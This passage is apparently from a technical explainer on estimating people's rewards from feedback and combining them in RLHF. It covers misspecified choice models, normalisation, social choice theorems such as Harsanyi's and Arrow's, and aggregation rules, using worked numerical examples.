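Suppose the system must choose between the middling outcome for certain and a lottery with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one. Under Bradley-Terry, the lottery is worth 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, so the certain outcome is better. Under the second model, it is worth 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005, so the lottery is better. The paper swaps the two probabilities, apparently by mistake. With a 39% chance of the good outcome, the lottery is worth −0.515 under Bradley-Terry and −0.105 under the second model, so the certain outcome is better under both.

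The models give different best actions only when the chance of the good outcome is between 60% and about 62%, and a wrong choice in that range does little harm. Still, the example proves that perfect knowledge of the preference rates can leave the best action undetermined. The harm can be larger when people answer more predictably. If someone always picks good over middling and middling over bad, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even lottery between good and bad is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second. Averaging over residents who gain or lose uses the same arithmetic, so an error shared by everybody's estimates can change the collective policy too.

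### When small mistakes lead to large errors

No choice model will be perfect, so developers need to know whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not guaranteed. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would leave the inferred order of policies roughly right.

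The two-place world from the discussion of demonstrations is an example. Ana has a discount factor of 0.9, and 80% of the time she chooses to go to the library or, if she is already there, to stay. The developers assume a factor of 0.91. Under that assumption, one reward function that explains her behaviour perfectly gives her −182 for going to the library, 18 for staying there, 198 for leaving it and −1.6 for staying at home. With a factor of 0.91, the later rewards outweigh the −182 for the trip. With Ana's real factor of 0.9, they don't, and the best policy under the same rewards is to stay at home.

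The example depends on huge rewards that nearly cancel out. If the developers assume that Ana's reward depends only on where she is, they would infer from her behaviour that the library is worth 1.54 more than home with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1.52 more with 0.91. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid the problem, but the restricted set has to contain the true one. A reward that depends only on place can't represent a dislike of the walk, for example.

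They also prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from reward functions that rank policies in almost opposite orders. For example, Ana might choose the library 50.1% of the time because she very slightly prefers it, or 49.9% of the time because she very slightly prefers home. Their measure counts these two preferences as complete opposites because it ignores how strong they are. Confusing the two would make Ana only slightly worse off, unless the developers later stretch everyone's rewards to the same range.

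In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative result. For tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press an accelerator, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

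Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. That means its curve bends downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. Suppose a difference in Ana's rewards is 1.10, so that Bradley-Terry predicts she will pick the better option 75% of the time, but she actually picks it 80% of the time. D is then 0.007. If no choice is more one-sided than 80 to 20, c is 0.16, and the bound limits the error to about 0.30. The fitted difference would be 1.39, an actual error of 0.29. If choices can be as one-sided as 99 to 1, c falls to about 0.01 and the bound rises to about 1.2.

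Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how their environment worked. They then recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. In each experiment they had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so the offsetting rewards in the two-place example could not arise.

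Skalse and Abate criticise this analysis for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. They add that distance between parameters can mislead, since doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the order of policies. Both sets of results suggest that improving the choice model is worthwhile when the reward model has few parameters and the data determine them. With a flexible reward model and data from a single environment, even a very accurate choice model gives little guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate.

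### Training people to fit the model

Developers can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using comparisons of short clips from a driving game. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Another model assumes that they prefer the clip with the better decisions. Suppose one clip shows Ana on a comfortable bus going the wrong way, and another shows her waiting in the rain for the right bus. People may prefer the bus clip under the first model, but they prefer the waiting clip under the second.

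In one experiment, the researchers showed people the relevant score for each clip; in another, they trained people to judge clips by a particular model; and in a third, they only reworded the question. Showing scores and training both brought people's answers close to whichever of these two models the researchers had chosen. Rewording had significant effects only for some models in some settings. When trained people had to apply what they had learned to a new task, their answers did not conform to one of the models at all, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. Showing scores is also impractical, because developers would already need to know the reward function.

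Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their rewards without changing the rewards themselves, but the two may be hard to separate. They describe people's judgements in RLHF as closer to survey measurements than to observations of stable preferences. If Ana has no settled view of the traffic scheme until someone asks her, training her to judge it in a certain way may help create the view that the developers then record. The driving game can't test this because its scoring system fixed the rewards in advance. For real issues, developers could compare trained residents with untrained ones and check whether the training also changed which final policy they were happy with.

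### People who change their answers

The standard choice models also assume that a person's rewards stay the same while developers collect the data. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six questions that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

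Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on difficult questions. Many of these changes are consistent with a stable Bradley-Terry model, which predicts inconsistent answers when two options are close in value. But models fitted to separate sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12) and some people changed much more than others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with fewer participants, also found that models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions.

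Personal reward models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with both inconsistent answers and shifting models than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. For the unstable group, models fitted to one session usually got worse as the number of later questions grew.

Fitting one model to all the answers of a person whose preferences changed can produce a preference they never had. If Ana gives waiting time a weight of 2 in the first session and 0 in the second, a model fitted to both gives it a weight of 0.8. Which session's answers developers should use depends on why she changed. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make the earlier answers better evidence, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The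 choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

### People who don't add up features

Most of the reward models described so far are weighted sums of features. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites an earlier qualitative study of kidney decisions in which 10 of 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. Suppose Ana's reward is 1 for an answer that is both accurate and clear, and 0 for any other answer. If she rates all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting weighted sum gives 0.75 to an answer with both qualities, 0.25 to an answer with only one, and −0.25 to an answer with neither.

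The developers then have to choose between a policy that always gives accurate but unclear answers and one that gives fully good answers half the time and useless ones the other half. The weighted sum gives both policies an average of 0.25, but Ana's true averages are 0 and 0.5. No number of extra ratings would reveal this difference while the developers keep the same formula.

Kitch and Shah prove that, for some preferences, any linear model can do as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. The same holds for more flexible models that add up a separate curve for each criterion, even with some interactions between criteria. Kitch and Shah propose assuming only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method penalises departures from a linear model and sets the penalty's strength using held-out data, so it can stay close to a linear model when the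 data don't support anything more complicated.

The method predicted overall scores better than linear regression in every dataset of Tripadvisor hotel ratings it was tested on. It cut by up to 69% the part of the error that a better model could remove, though this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The method fits one function to a whole community of evaluators, whereas 20 answers from a single resident would rarely be enough to reveal a complicated rule. It also requires criteria on which more is always better, which rules out the length of an answer but probably not its accuracy.

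### Checking one person's estimate

Repeating questions can help separate noise from change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks one of two options 90% of the time will give different answers to the original question and its repeat 18% of the time. That figure should be the same whether the repeat comes ten minutes or a week later. If it rises to 30% after a week, either the person's rewards or their way of answering has changed. Reliably telling 18% from 30% takes about 200 repeats at each interval, though, so for one person this check will detect only large changes.

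Repeating questions also shows how well any model could predict a person's answers. If Ana gives the same answer 70% of the time when asked again, the best possible model would predict between 70% and 82% of her answers. It would predict 70% if she has firm views on some questions and guesses on the rest, and 82% if she is equally unsure about all of them.

Held-out answers test whether a reward model predicts what a person will say. Developers should hold out a later session or a new kind of question as well as a random sample, because a random sample contains the same habits as the training data. If Ana always picks the longer text because it looks thorough, a model that rewards length will predict her held-out choices very well. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies also helps. If Ana clicks at random on a fifth of the questions, she will pick even an obviously better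 option only 90% of the time. A few questions with obvious answers would reveal this, and developers could add a rate of random clicks to the choice model.

Good predictions still don't show that the rewards are right, since the two models in the lottery example predict all three preference rates equally well. Developers can fit rival choice models to the same person's answers and check whether the models lead to different policies. If so, they can look for a question on which the models' predictions differ. Suppose the lottery example had a fourth outcome that loses to the bad one 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that the middling outcome will beat the fourth 94.1% of the time, and the second model predicts 95.5%. Telling these rates apart would take more than a thousand answers, so developers may have to test the general shape of the choice model on many people's data.

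Developers can detect larger differences more easily if they design the questions around them. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked people in Israel for their ideal budget, then offered them pairs of alternatives that two rival reward functions ranked differently. Suppose someone's ideal split between three departments is 50, 30 and 20. If they care about the total amount that goes to the wrong place, they should prefer 41, 30 and 29 to 43, 26 and 31. If they care most about the department that gets the smallest share of its ideal amount, they should prefer the second budget.

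None of the five standard formulas tested consistently explained most people's choices. In a comparison with at least one rival, each formula consistently matched the choices of fewer than a quarter of participants. But almost 90% of participants answered consistently with a much weaker assumption, that a budget gets better as it moves straight towards the person's ideal.

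## Putting rewards on a common scale and combining them

Even with perfect estimates of what each resident wants, the developers would still have many reward functions and only one policy to choose. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share the assistant, which could come in version P, Q or R. Their estimated rewards are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 0 | 5 | 4 |
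| Total | 15 | 13 | 13 |

P has the highest total. If the developers double Chloe's numbers, the totals become 15, 18 and 17, and Q wins. Yet the doubled numbers represent the same preferences, since Chloe still likes Q best and P least, and her preference for R over P is still four times as strong as her preference for Q over R.

### What the data leave open

As the library example showed, behaviour that is optimal for a reward function r is also optimal for a × r + b, for any positive a and any b. Chloe's behaviour therefore can't show which set of numbers is right.

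Comparisons don't solve the problem. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a number for each reward difference, but that number is the strength of the person's preference multiplied by β, which measures how carefully they answer. Comparisons can't separate the two. Suppose Chloe's real rewards were 0, 10 and 8, and she answered half as carefully as her neighbours. The developers would fit the same numbers as in the table and choose P, although Q would have the highest true total.

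Response times may also help put rewards on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues mention that how long people take to answer can indicate how strongly they feel. But to use this data, developers would have to assume that equally quick answers from two people reflect equally strong feelings.

The unknown constant b makes no difference to which total is highest, but it does matter for rules that protect the worst-off.

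### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up rewards was published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries, and the group's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility, so each prefers the lottery with the higher expected reward. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that the group's reward function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

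In outline, the proof uses the last assumption to show that the group's reward can depend only on the individuals' expected rewards. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries gives each individual the average of their expected rewards from the two, and the same must hold for the group. The group's reward must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' rewards. Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to justify their aim of recovering the population's average reward.

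Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and giving Chloe a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling her numbers. Raising her weight above 1.4 changes the choice from P to Q. If Ben and Chloe both get a weight of 2, the totals for P, Q and R are 21, 21 and 22, so the choice is R. All three options are therefore compatible with the theorem.

Choosing the weights requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Moving from R to P is worth 5 to Ana, and moving from P to Q is worth 5 to Chloe, but nothing either of them does can show that these two fives are equal. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that such comparisons have a factual basis, but people make them all the time. Hardly anyone would deny that missing the last bus home is worse for one resident than reading an extra sentence is for another. Developers who add up rewards can't avoid the comparison, because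 the fitting procedure will in effect set any weights they don't choose themselves.

### Normalisations

Developers usually set the scale by a fixed formula. One common choice stretches each person's rewards so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1:

r′(x) = (r(x) − min r) / (max r − min r)

Ana's rewards for P, Q and R become 1, 0.2 and 0. Ben's become 1, 0 and 0.67, and Chloe's become 0, 1 and 0.8. The totals are 2, 1.2 and 1.47, so P wins, and doubling Chloe's original numbers no longer changes the result. The value judgement is that the gap between best and worst options counts equally for everybody, so someone who barely cares about any of the options gets as much influence as someone whose safety depends on them.

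The result also depends on which options are included. Suppose the developers add a version S that is worth −11 to Ana, −4 to Ben and 0 to Chloe. Nobody would choose S, but it widens Ana's and Ben's ranges, which shrinks the scaled differences between their other options. The totals for P, Q and R become 2, 2.5 and 2.45, so Q wins.

Developers can instead divide each person's rewards by their standard deviation, so that everyone's rewards have a variance of 1 across the listed options. This favours people who object strongly to a few of the options. Suppose one resident finds 99 of 100 answers equally good and the last one terrible, while another likes half of the answers and dislikes the other half. If rewards are scaled to range from 0 to 1, the gap between a good and a bad answer is 1 for both people. With unit variance, it is about 10 for the first resident and 2 for the second. Whether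 the first resident should get this extra weight depends on whether their objection is serious or merely unusual.

With only two options, both formulas give everyone who has a preference the same influence, so summing the results amounts to a majority vote. In the earlier example of a town where 60% of residents prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 5, A wins under both formulas.

The remaining common choice is to use the Bradley-Terry estimates as they are, which assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy (the same β). Any difference in consistency then counts as a difference in how much people care. This has some appeal, since people often answer more consistently about things that matter to them. But it reduces the influence of residents who are tired or answering in a second language. It also favours people who find the questions easy, regardless of how much is at stake for them.

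The earlier theorems on lost average reward make two of these assumptions together, that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that everyone shares the same noise level η. Developers can partly check this combination against data. If η is 3, for instance, nobody should pick one option over another more than about 95% of the time. People who exceed that rate on many questions have either stronger preferences or a lower noise level than the assumptions allow.

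### The sum, the minimum and the Nash product

Once the rewards are on a common scale, the sum scores an option x by

r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_N(x)

and chooses P for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Dividing by N to get the average changes nothing. The sum ignores how the rewards are distributed, so P wins even though Chloe gets 0.

The minimum rule scores each option by the reward of whoever is worst off, min rᵢ(x). P, Q and R score 0, 3 and 4, so R wins. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, applies this rule to language models by fitting reward models for different groups of users and training the policy to maximise the lowest group's reward. The rule protects minorities, but it can greatly reduce everyone else's reward. Choosing R instead of P lowers Ana's reward by 5 and Ben's by 1, and the rule would still choose R if P gave Ana 500 more than R.

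The minimum depends heavily on how the developers set the level of each person's rewards. They might give everybody a reward of 0 for the version the town already uses and measure the others against it. If that version is P, Chloe's rewards stay the same, Ana's become 0, −4 and −5, and Ben's become 0, −3 and −1. P then has the highest minimum. If the town already uses Q or R, that version has the highest minimum instead. With this baseline, any change that makes somebody worse off scores below 0, so a single resident can block it.

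The Nash rule multiplies the rewards:

r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × r_N(x)

The products are 0, 75 and 80, so R narrowly wins again. Multiplication favours equality but still counts everyone's reward, not just the worst-off person's. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both answers have the same total, but for any two people from opposite halves the products are 4 and 3, so the Nash rule selects the equal one.

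Doubling Chloe's rewards doubles all three products and leaves the choice unchanged, so the Nash rule doesn't need a common unit. It does need a meaningful zero for each person, and no reward can be negative. If we add 3 to each of Chloe's rewards, the products become 162, 120 and 140, and P wins.

Nash's original bargaining solution, which Park and colleagues mention as a variant, removes this dependence by subtracting each person's lowest reward before multiplying. In the table, P is Chloe's worst option, Q is Ben's and R is Ana's, so all three products are 0 and the options tie.

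This is less of a problem if the policy can choose at random. Maximizing the product of everyone's expected gains gives a policy that uses P about 56% of the time, R 30% and Q 13%. Choosing at random also improves the minimum rule's result on the original table. A policy that uses Q a third of the time and R two thirds gives Ana, Ben and Chloe an expected reward of 4.33 each, compared with 4 for the worst-off person under R alone.

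The gain from mixing disappears if the developers apply the rule to each outcome and then average, as Park and colleagues do in their training objective. The worst-off person gets 3 under Q and 4 under R, so the mixture scores 3.67, less than R's 4. The developers have to decide whether people should do equally well on average or every time. The average may be enough for bus questions that residents ask daily. For a single decision about the traffic scheme, knowing that he might have done better would be little comfort to Ben.

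### One family of rules

Park and colleagues connect the average and the minimum with a formula that has one adjustable number a:

(1/a) × log( (exp(a r₁) + … + exp(a r_N)) / N )

As a approaches 0, this becomes the average reward. For very negative a, it approaches the minimum, and for very large positive a, the maximum. The scores in the example are:

| a | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
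| −0.05 | 4.64 | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| −0.1 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.32 |
| −1 | 1.10 | 3.86 | 4.24 |

The choice moves from P to R at about −0.094. The researchers justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory:

- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward and leaving the others unchanged is an improvement.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter who gets which reward.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards don't cause sudden changes in the ranking.
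- Independence of unconcerned agents: a person who gets the same reward from two options has no influence on how they rank.
- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the ranking.
- The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, if the total stays the same and the two don't swap places.

Positive values of a violate the last of these axioms, although Park and colleagues present the whole family as satisfying them all. With a = 1, rewards of 2 and 4 score 3.43, while the more equal 3 and 3 score only 3. With a = 0 the two are tied, so only negative values reward equality. The paper's definition of translation independence also allows a different constant to be added to each person's rewards, but when a isn't 0 the formula guarantees the same ranking only if everyone gets the same constant.

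The number a sets how much the rule favors equality, but its effect also depends on the unit of reward. With a = −0.05, the rule chooses P. Doubling everybody's rewards has the same effect on the ranking as changing a to −0.1, so the rule then chooses R. Developers therefore can't reuse another project's value of a unless both projects measure rewards on the same scale.

If the ranking should stay the same when everybody's rewards are multiplied by the same number, the suitable rules are those that average powers of the rewards, a family that includes the Nash product. Zhong and colleagues use rules of this kind. The average belongs to both families and is the only rule in either that keeps the ranking unchanged both when the same constant is added to everybody's rewards and when those rewards are multiplied by the same number.

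### Voting on predicted rankings

Developers can avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of each person's estimated rewards. Ana ranks P, Q, R; Ben ranks P, R, Q; and Chloe ranks Q, R, P. The Borda scores are 4 for P, 3 for Q and 2 for R. Multiplying Chloe's rewards by any positive number doesn't change her ranking, so P still wins.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice | If Chloe's numbers double |
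|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 13 | 13 | P | Q |
| Sum after scaling to 0–1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.47 | P | P |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 | 4 | R | R |
| Nash product | 0 | 75 | 80 | R | R |
| Park and colleagues, a = −0.1 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.32 | R | Q |
| Borda count | 4 | 3 | 2 | P | P |

The minimum rule happens to choose the same option when the developers double Chloe's numbers. If they halve her numbers instead, the minimum scores become 0, 2.5 and 2, and the choice changes to Q.

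Borda scores depend on which options are listed, not on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the developers add two near-copies of Q that everyone likes very slightly less than Q. Ana and Chloe then rank Q above more options, and the scores become 8 for P and 9 for Q. Such copies don't affect the sum of rewards, but they are common because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for pooled Bradley-Terry fitting, which behaves like the Borda count. The correction weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it, under a chosen measure of closeness, so a cluster of paraphrases counts for little more than a single answer.

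Voting rules can also return a randomized policy. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or mixture of options has a majority margin over it on average. P beats both Q and R by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery always chooses P. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery then chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice. Nash learning from human feedback aims for the same kind of solution. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect this solution, though adding near-copies can.

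### Arrow's theorem

Every voting rule has some such weakness. Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951 for rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. In Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, the conditions on such a rule for human feedback are:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on how people feel about a third. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
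- The group's preferences are transitive: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- No single person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Deciding each pair by majority vote breaks transitivity in the example with 23 voters, and the Borda count breaks independence when copies of Q reverse the order of P and Q. Conitzer and colleagues conclude more generally that rules based on rankings have to give up some independence.

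Mishra concludes that no single voting rule can settle how to align an AI system democratically, and asks developers to publish the rule they use. That request makes sense even without the theorem, since different rules can choose different winners from the same data. Dai and Fleisig reject the stronger claim that Arrow's result makes it hopeless to base decisions directly on the public's input. They stress that the conditions that matter depend on the decision. Independence may matter more for an assistant than in an election, because chance partly determines which answers are on the list.

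Numerical rewards can avoid Arrow's result, because his theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the numbers in the table are comparable between people, the sum meets all four conditions. For example, whether P beats Q depends only on the rewards for P and Q, and nobody is a dictator. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that no rule can meet all four conditions if it has to give the same result however we rescale and shift each person's rewards. Scaling everyone's rewards to a range of 0 to 1 removes the effect of rescaling but gives up independence, which is why the unwanted option S could change the winner from P to Q. Developers who want to keep all of Arrow's conditions therefore have to compare people's rewards in some way.

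### Voting over policies

The Borda count needs a list of options, but an assistant that acts over many steps has a vast number of possible policies, and infinitely many if it can choose actions at random. *Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, shows how to vote on all of them at once.

The method describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. With 243 states and 6 actions, that makes 1,458 frequencies. They can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the policy has to enter each state as often as it leaves. The sets of frequencies that meet these conditions form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. A person's expected reward from a policy is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the person's reward for that state and action.

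The example with P, Q and R has one state and three actions, so its polytope is a triangle. The corners are the policies that always use P, Q or R, and the centre is the policy that uses each a third of the time. The triangle contains infinitely many policies, so the researchers measure area, or volume in higher dimensions, instead of counting the policies that rank below a given one. A policy's rank for Chloe is the share of the triangle that she likes less. That share is 100% for always using Q, 80% for always using R, and zero for always using P. Rescaling her rewards doesn't change these shares.

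With ranks defined this way, the researchers adapt several rules from social choice theory. Under the *proportional veto core*, any share of the people can rule out the same share of the policies. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of policies to it, and that set makes up more than 40% of the total. Among three people, each can block any policy in their own bottom third. This rules out P, Q and R as fixed choices, because each is somebody's worst, so only mixtures remain. To find a policy in the core, the researchers let each person in turn remove the policies they like least, amounting to nearly 1/n of the total volume. The researchers then choose the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

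*Quantile fairness* asks for a policy that ranks well for everybody. A policy is q-quantile fair if each person likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. The researchers prove that some policy always achieves

q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

where ℓ is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. This is 4/9, or 44%, for the triangle, and it never falls below 1/e, about 37%. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any straight cut through that point leaves at least this share of the volume on each side, so nobody can rank the corresponding policy lower than this. The bound is the best possible in general. If there are ℓ actions and ℓ people, each of whom wants a different action, no policy can do better for all of them.

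The central policy doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the algorithm looks for a better one. It finds the highest q for which some policy gives everyone enough reward. Checking each q means solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the best policy uses P about 30% of the time, Q 30% and R 40%, and each of them prefers it to about 48% of all policies. Always using P is still the Borda choice when we measure ranks by area, but Ana and Ben prefer it to 100% of all policies and Chloe prefers it to 0%.

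Some voting rules are much harder to compute. In the researchers' version of approval voting, a person approves of a policy if it beats a set share of all policies. If that share is at most 1/e, an efficient method can find a policy that everyone approves of. If it is more than 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists for all cases unless P equals NP. In practice, the researchers use mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no variables.

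They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at each step. Warehouses left alone can become risky and then have an incident. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and the researchers set people's penalties for incidents on very different scales. The table shows averages over 10 random versions of the problem. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's rewards, so higher is better.

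| Rule | 5 people: Gini | 5 people: Nash | 10 people: Gini | 10 people: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, top 20% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, top 10% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Each of the five people cared about a different warehouse, and each of the ten cared about a random set of warehouses. Summing the rewards nearly ignored one person. Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, while the Borda count did slightly better on Nash welfare among the ten.

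This comparison favours the rules based on ranks because both measures use rewards scaled to a range of 0 to 1, whereas the sum and the minimum used raw rewards, whose scales the researchers had made unequal. The experiment therefore shows how much damage unequal scales can do, but not that ranks do better than scaling everyone's rewards to the same range and adding them up.

Measuring by volume also brings back the problem of copies. If the assistant could give answer Q in two wordings, the triangle would become a tetrahedron. A randomly drawn policy would then give Q half the time on average instead of a third, and everyone's ranks would change.

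According to the researchers, the method can handle a few thousand people, states and actions. That is far too few for a chatbot's open-ended conversations. They also assume that the developers have recovered every person's reward function accurately. Using ranks removes errors of scale, but errors in the relative sizes of Chloe's rewards still change her ranking of the policies.

### Averaging the models or letting them vote

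Developers with fitted reward models can either average the models or let each one vote. Aouad and colleagues point out that if every resident's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, averaging the residents' weights gives the same result as averaging their rewards. The developers then need only one set of weights to train the policy and can delete the individual ones. This shortcut works only for sums and averages, because the minimum and the Nash product have to be computed from each person's separate reward. It also fails if each resident has a separately trained neural network, because the same weight can mean different things in two networks. The developers then have to average the networks' rewards instead.

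Voting keeps the individual reward models separate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a version in which the system generates several candidate answers to each question, predicts how a representative sample of people would rate them, and returns the winner. With 1,000 simulated voters and 20 candidates, it computes 20,000 ratings per question, compared with 20 for an averaged model. To avoid this computation, developers can run the votes in advance and train the assistant to imitate the winning answers.

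Averaging reward models preserves how strongly people feel, along with any error in the scale. If a fitting error makes Chloe's rewards ten times too large, she dominates the average, whereas in a vote she still has one ballot. Voting seems safer when the developers have no good reason to trust the scale and can list sensible options. Averaging is more attractive when strength of feeling matters and the feedback measures it in a comparable way, for example in hours of travel time saved.

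Neither approach guarantees a minority any influence over time. If the assistant has to choose between P, Q and R every week, both the sum and the Borda count choose P each time, and Chloe always gets 0. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that let people take turns. Its basic requirement is that if a third of the voters all approve of the same option in every round, they should get their way in about a third of the rounds.

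One rule that satisfies it, proportional approval voting, gives a voter 1 point for the first decision they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then chooses the sequence of decisions with the most total points. If Ana and Ben approve only of P and Chloe only of Q for three weeks, choosing P every week scores 3.67. Choosing P twice and Q once scores 4, so Chloe gets her choice in one of the three weeks. This rule needs everyone's preferences in advance. Sequential Phragmén, another rule that Chandak and colleagues study, decides round by round but gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. In their test with reward models for different countries, voting with such rules spread rewards more evenly than using a single pooled model.

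### When to use several policies

Sometimes it is better to offer more than one version than to compromise on a single one. If Ana and Ben use version P and Chloe uses Q, their rewards are 9, 6 and 5, and everyone gets their favourite. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who disagree about dinner and split up between two restaurants. The developers can form the groups in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and then group people who want similar things.

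Splitting people among several assistants works best for choices that affect only the person who makes them. Chloe can have short answers without making Ben's any shorter, so their preferences about length don't need to be combined. A traffic scheme or a delivery of donated food affects everybody, however many assistants the town runs, so the town has to decide collectively.

The boundary is less clear when people care about what others get. Mishra uses a theorem by Sen to argue for systems that serve narrower groups. Suppose the assistant can send a gossip column to Ana, to Ben or to nobody. Ana would most like nobody to get it, but she would rather read it herself than have Ben read it. Ben would most like Ana to get it, then himself, then nobody. If each of them decides about their own copy, Ana refuses and Ben accepts. Ben then gets the column, although both would prefer that Ana got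 it. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both personal choices of this kind and unanimous preferences. The conflict arises because Ana and Ben care about each other's reading, so letting each person choose doesn't cause it when residents care only about their own settings.

Using several policies also has drawbacks. Each policy needs enough data from its own users. Conitzer and colleagues note that using separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, that some institutions, such as a national government, may need a single system for everyone, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues warn that an assistant fitted to one user may narrow the range of information that person sees and reinforce their existing views.

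A single system can sometimes avoid both the compromise and the split by showing several answers side by side or letting users say which perspective they want. For a disputed question about the traffic scheme, an assistant that sets out the main positions may serve Ana, Ben and Chloe better than one that gives the answer with the highest total reward.

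## How estimation errors carry into the collective policy

The last section compared aggregation rules as if the developers knew each resident's rewards exactly. Real estimates contain errors, and averaging can remove most of the error, but taking the minimum can amplify it.

### Errors in the average

Suppose the developers estimate how much each of N residents prefers one policy to another, and each estimate has an error with variance s². If any two residents' errors have a correlation of c, the error in the average has variance

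s² × (c + (1 − c)/N)

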